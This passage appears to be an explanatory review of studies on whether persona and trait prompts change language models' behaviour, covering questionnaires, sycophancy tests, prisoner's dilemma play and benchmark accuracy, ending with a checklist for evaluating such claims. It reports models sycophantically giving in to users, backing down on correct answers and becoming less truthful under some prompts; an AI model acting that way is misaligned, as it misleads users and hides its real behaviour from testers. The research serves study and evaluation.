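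Han and colleagues tested whether prompted personas change behaviour, using prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three phrasings of the prompt. Sycophancy changed little and inconsistently, though the effect was significant in at least one case. A persona described as disciplined and focused raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

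The researchers conclude that persona prompts change what models say about themselves more than how they behave. However, both personas they tested encouraged traits that tuned models already claim to have. They did not test a disagreeable persona, which would have had much more room to differ from the default.

### Specific questions and separate conversations

Broad traits don't predict specific actions well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by largely the same team, therefore compares the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47.

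The difference is in how specific the questions are. A broad question is whether the model sees itself as "someone who is cautious", while a specific one is whether it intends to "flip cards carefully" in this game. The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of question and four tasks similar to the earlier ones, with the questions and task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table gives correlations between the models' answers and their behaviour, using answers about attitude for the honesty task and about intention for the others.

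| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No reliable change |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07 with behaviour on any task, even within the same conversation. Unreliable answers can't easily explain this, since the Big Five scores were about as reliable as people's when the variation in scores came from personas.

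Giving a model a questionnaire and a behaviour test in the same conversation can hide sycophancy. After answering questions about using independent judgement, the models almost never gave in to the user. When the questionnaire and test were in separate conversations, several of the same models gave in most of the time, and Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed their behaviour almost completely. In the shared conversation, the questionnaire had worked like an instruction. A company that ran both in one conversation could wrongly conclude that its chatbot resists pressure from customers.

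The negative correlations for stereotyping are harder to interpret. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compares them to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, but they may have a simpler explanation. Each correlation combines questions about two opposite policies, here sorting words without bias and sorting them by quick intuition. The behaviour score measures how well the sorting fits the policy in question. If a model strongly endorses unbiased sorting, rejects intuitive sorting and then always sorts by stereotype, its behaviour fits the policy it rejected. The correlation is then strongly negative, even if the model's stated intentions had no effect on the sorting.

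The same arithmetic could produce honesty's positive correlation in a model that always endorses one policy and always follows it. Knowing that the model is consistent in this way would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that a change in the model's answers predicts a change in its behaviour.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Giving models 30 different characters to play didn't produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other nine, and it weakened the correlation in these two. The personas made self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next in three quarters of the model and task combinations, so a tester who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that they worked.

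The practical advice is to ask the model about the exact behaviour being studied and to test it in a new conversation. The questionnaire is often unnecessary, because anyone who can describe the behaviour precisely enough to ask about it can usually set up a task that tests it.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The prompts in that experiment gave the characters jobs and backgrounds and did not set one trait at a time. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai and colleagues set traits one at a time and measured the effect on how GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

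In each condition, each model played 100 ten-round games against each of five simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. "Tit for tat" began by cooperating and then copied the model's last move, while "grim trigger" cooperated until the model defected and then defected for the rest of the game.

The researchers first told each model its own average scores from the Big Five Inventory. This made all three models more cooperative, although the information should have been redundant. GPT-4o cooperated much more with the random program and the one that always defected, which lowered its score in the game. Before GPT-5 was told its personality scores, it often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Against tit for tat, this earns 32 points instead of the 30 for cooperating throughout. Afterwards, it cooperated nearly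 all the time with the three programs that reward or allow cooperation.

A description of a model's default personality is therefore not a neutral control. The agreeableness score of 4.27 may have acted as an instruction to be nice. To isolate the effect of changing a trait, a tester should compare the changed prompt with one that states the default scores, as this study did, and also include a condition with no personality information.

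The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had by far the most consistent effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the programs, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with all of them. Raising it to 5 had smaller effects, unsurprisingly, since the default was already above 4. GPT-5 in particular still limited its cooperation with opponents that exploited it.

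Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply matching the word "agreeableness" to cooperation, because they adjusted to their opponents. The models did adjust in many conditions, but not in the most striking one. Against tit for tat, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round, even though this earns only 14 points, less than half of what cooperation earns. This looks more like following a rule that disagreeable players defect than like selfishly trying to win. GPT-5's reasoning was also set to the minimum, so it might have found a better selfish strategy at a higher setting.

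The result is still good evidence that a trait prompt can change choices as well as style. It is also consistent with the negotiation experiments, where agreeable agents conceded more.

### Careless answers

A personality prompt can also affect how well a model performs tasks. Fitz and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models trait prompts built from Serapio-García and colleagues' adjective lists. The prompt for low conscientiousness included "extremely messy", "extremely lazy", "extremely unsure" and "extremely careless".

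A questionnaire confirmed that the prompts worked. GPT-4.1's conscientiousness fell from 4.05 to about 1.1 on a five-point scale, and the other models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 after prompting. The prompt also raised GPT-4.1's neuroticism by 1.4 points and lowered its agreeableness by 1.3, so changes in those traits could also explain any effect on its work.

The models then took standard tests. The table compares prompts for high and low conscientiousness, averaged over several wordings and repeated runs.

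| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| First answer correct, sycophancy test | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| Admits a mistake when a user objects, sycophancy test | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The careless characters did worse throughout, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fitz and colleagues describe losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests, while the gaps between these averages are 14 points or less, except for admitting mistakes. Their worked example for MMLU also uses averages of 84.6 and 70.0 per cent, a gap of 14.6 points, which is more than three times as large as the one in the table.

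The model may be acting careless rather than losing ability, but a user gets the wrong answer either way. *BIG5-CHAT* likewise found that prompting a model for low conscientiousness made it worse at mathematics, while fine-tuning it for the trait did not.

Prompting for an appealing trait can also make a model's answers less truthful. Prompts for high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, but had little effect on general knowledge. Anyone who prompts an assistant to be more extraverted should therefore check that its answers are still true.

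Fitz and colleagues found a large change in how often models backed down, while Han and colleagues found that personas barely affected sycophancy. Differences between the tests may explain this. Han and colleagues tested an agreeable persona, which is close to the default, on moral dilemmas with no correct answer. Fitz and colleagues used factual questions and told the model it was "extremely unsure", which is close to an instruction to back down. Repeating their test without that phrase would show how much of the effect comes from the rest of the personality.

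A similar explanation fits the card games. The word "disciplined" doesn't indicate how many cards to turn over, but a very low agreeableness score does suggest defecting. Trait prompts may change behaviour mainly when the trait's name or adjectives suggest what to do in the task. If so, a prompt's success in one task is weak evidence that it will work in tasks where it is less obvious how the character would act.

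### A checklist for claims about prompted personality

Suppose someone reports that a prompt gave a model an agreeable personality. Five checks show how much of that claim the evidence supports.

| Check | How to run it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Collect 20 new texts with the prompt, 20 with its opposite and 20 with neither | The difference may be chance |
| A second measure | Have readers who don't know the prompt score the texts, with the prompt's adjectives removed | The model describes the trait without showing it |
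| A second format | Use the same facts and prompts for another kind of text | The effect is limited to one kind of writing |
| A long conversation | Score turns 1 to 6 and 13 to 18 separately, without telling the judge which is which | The character fades |
| A behavioural task | Predict the result in advance, then run the task in a conversation with no questionnaire | The prompt changes style but not choices |

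Twenty texts per group are enough to estimate a difference to within about 0.6 standard deviations either way. That is precise enough to detect the large effects that strong trait prompts usually have, but not the smaller effect of a prompt like "a bit talkative". Testing a prompt for the opposite trait matters most when the model already shows the trait by default, such as when testing kindness in a model that is already kind.

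A failed check narrows the claim, but the claim can still be useful. A novelist who wants one story in a gloomy voice does not need a character that lasts for 18 turns, while a company deploying a negotiating agent should care most about the behavioural task.

*PersonaLLM*, in which GPT-4 played 320 characters, easily passes the first check, with ten characters for each combination of traits and very large questionnaire differences between high and low trait levels. The result of the second check depends on the trait. Readers recognised extraversion fairly well but could barely detect openness.

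The study didn't run the other three checks. The characters wrote only personal stories, had no long conversations and never made a choice that affected anyone. The study therefore supports the claim that a short prompt makes GPT-4 describe itself as instructed and write stories that sound extraverted or introverted, but not yet the claim that the prompt gives it a personality that would carry over to other work.

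Filling these gaps would take fairly little work. The same characters could review Mr Harris's rye loaf, answer 18 questions about the bakery from a neutral partner and play ten rounds against tit for tat. The game would be especially useful for studying agreeableness. Individual readers could hardly detect that trait in the stories, but it may still strongly affect what the characters do, as it did when GPT-4o stopped cooperating.
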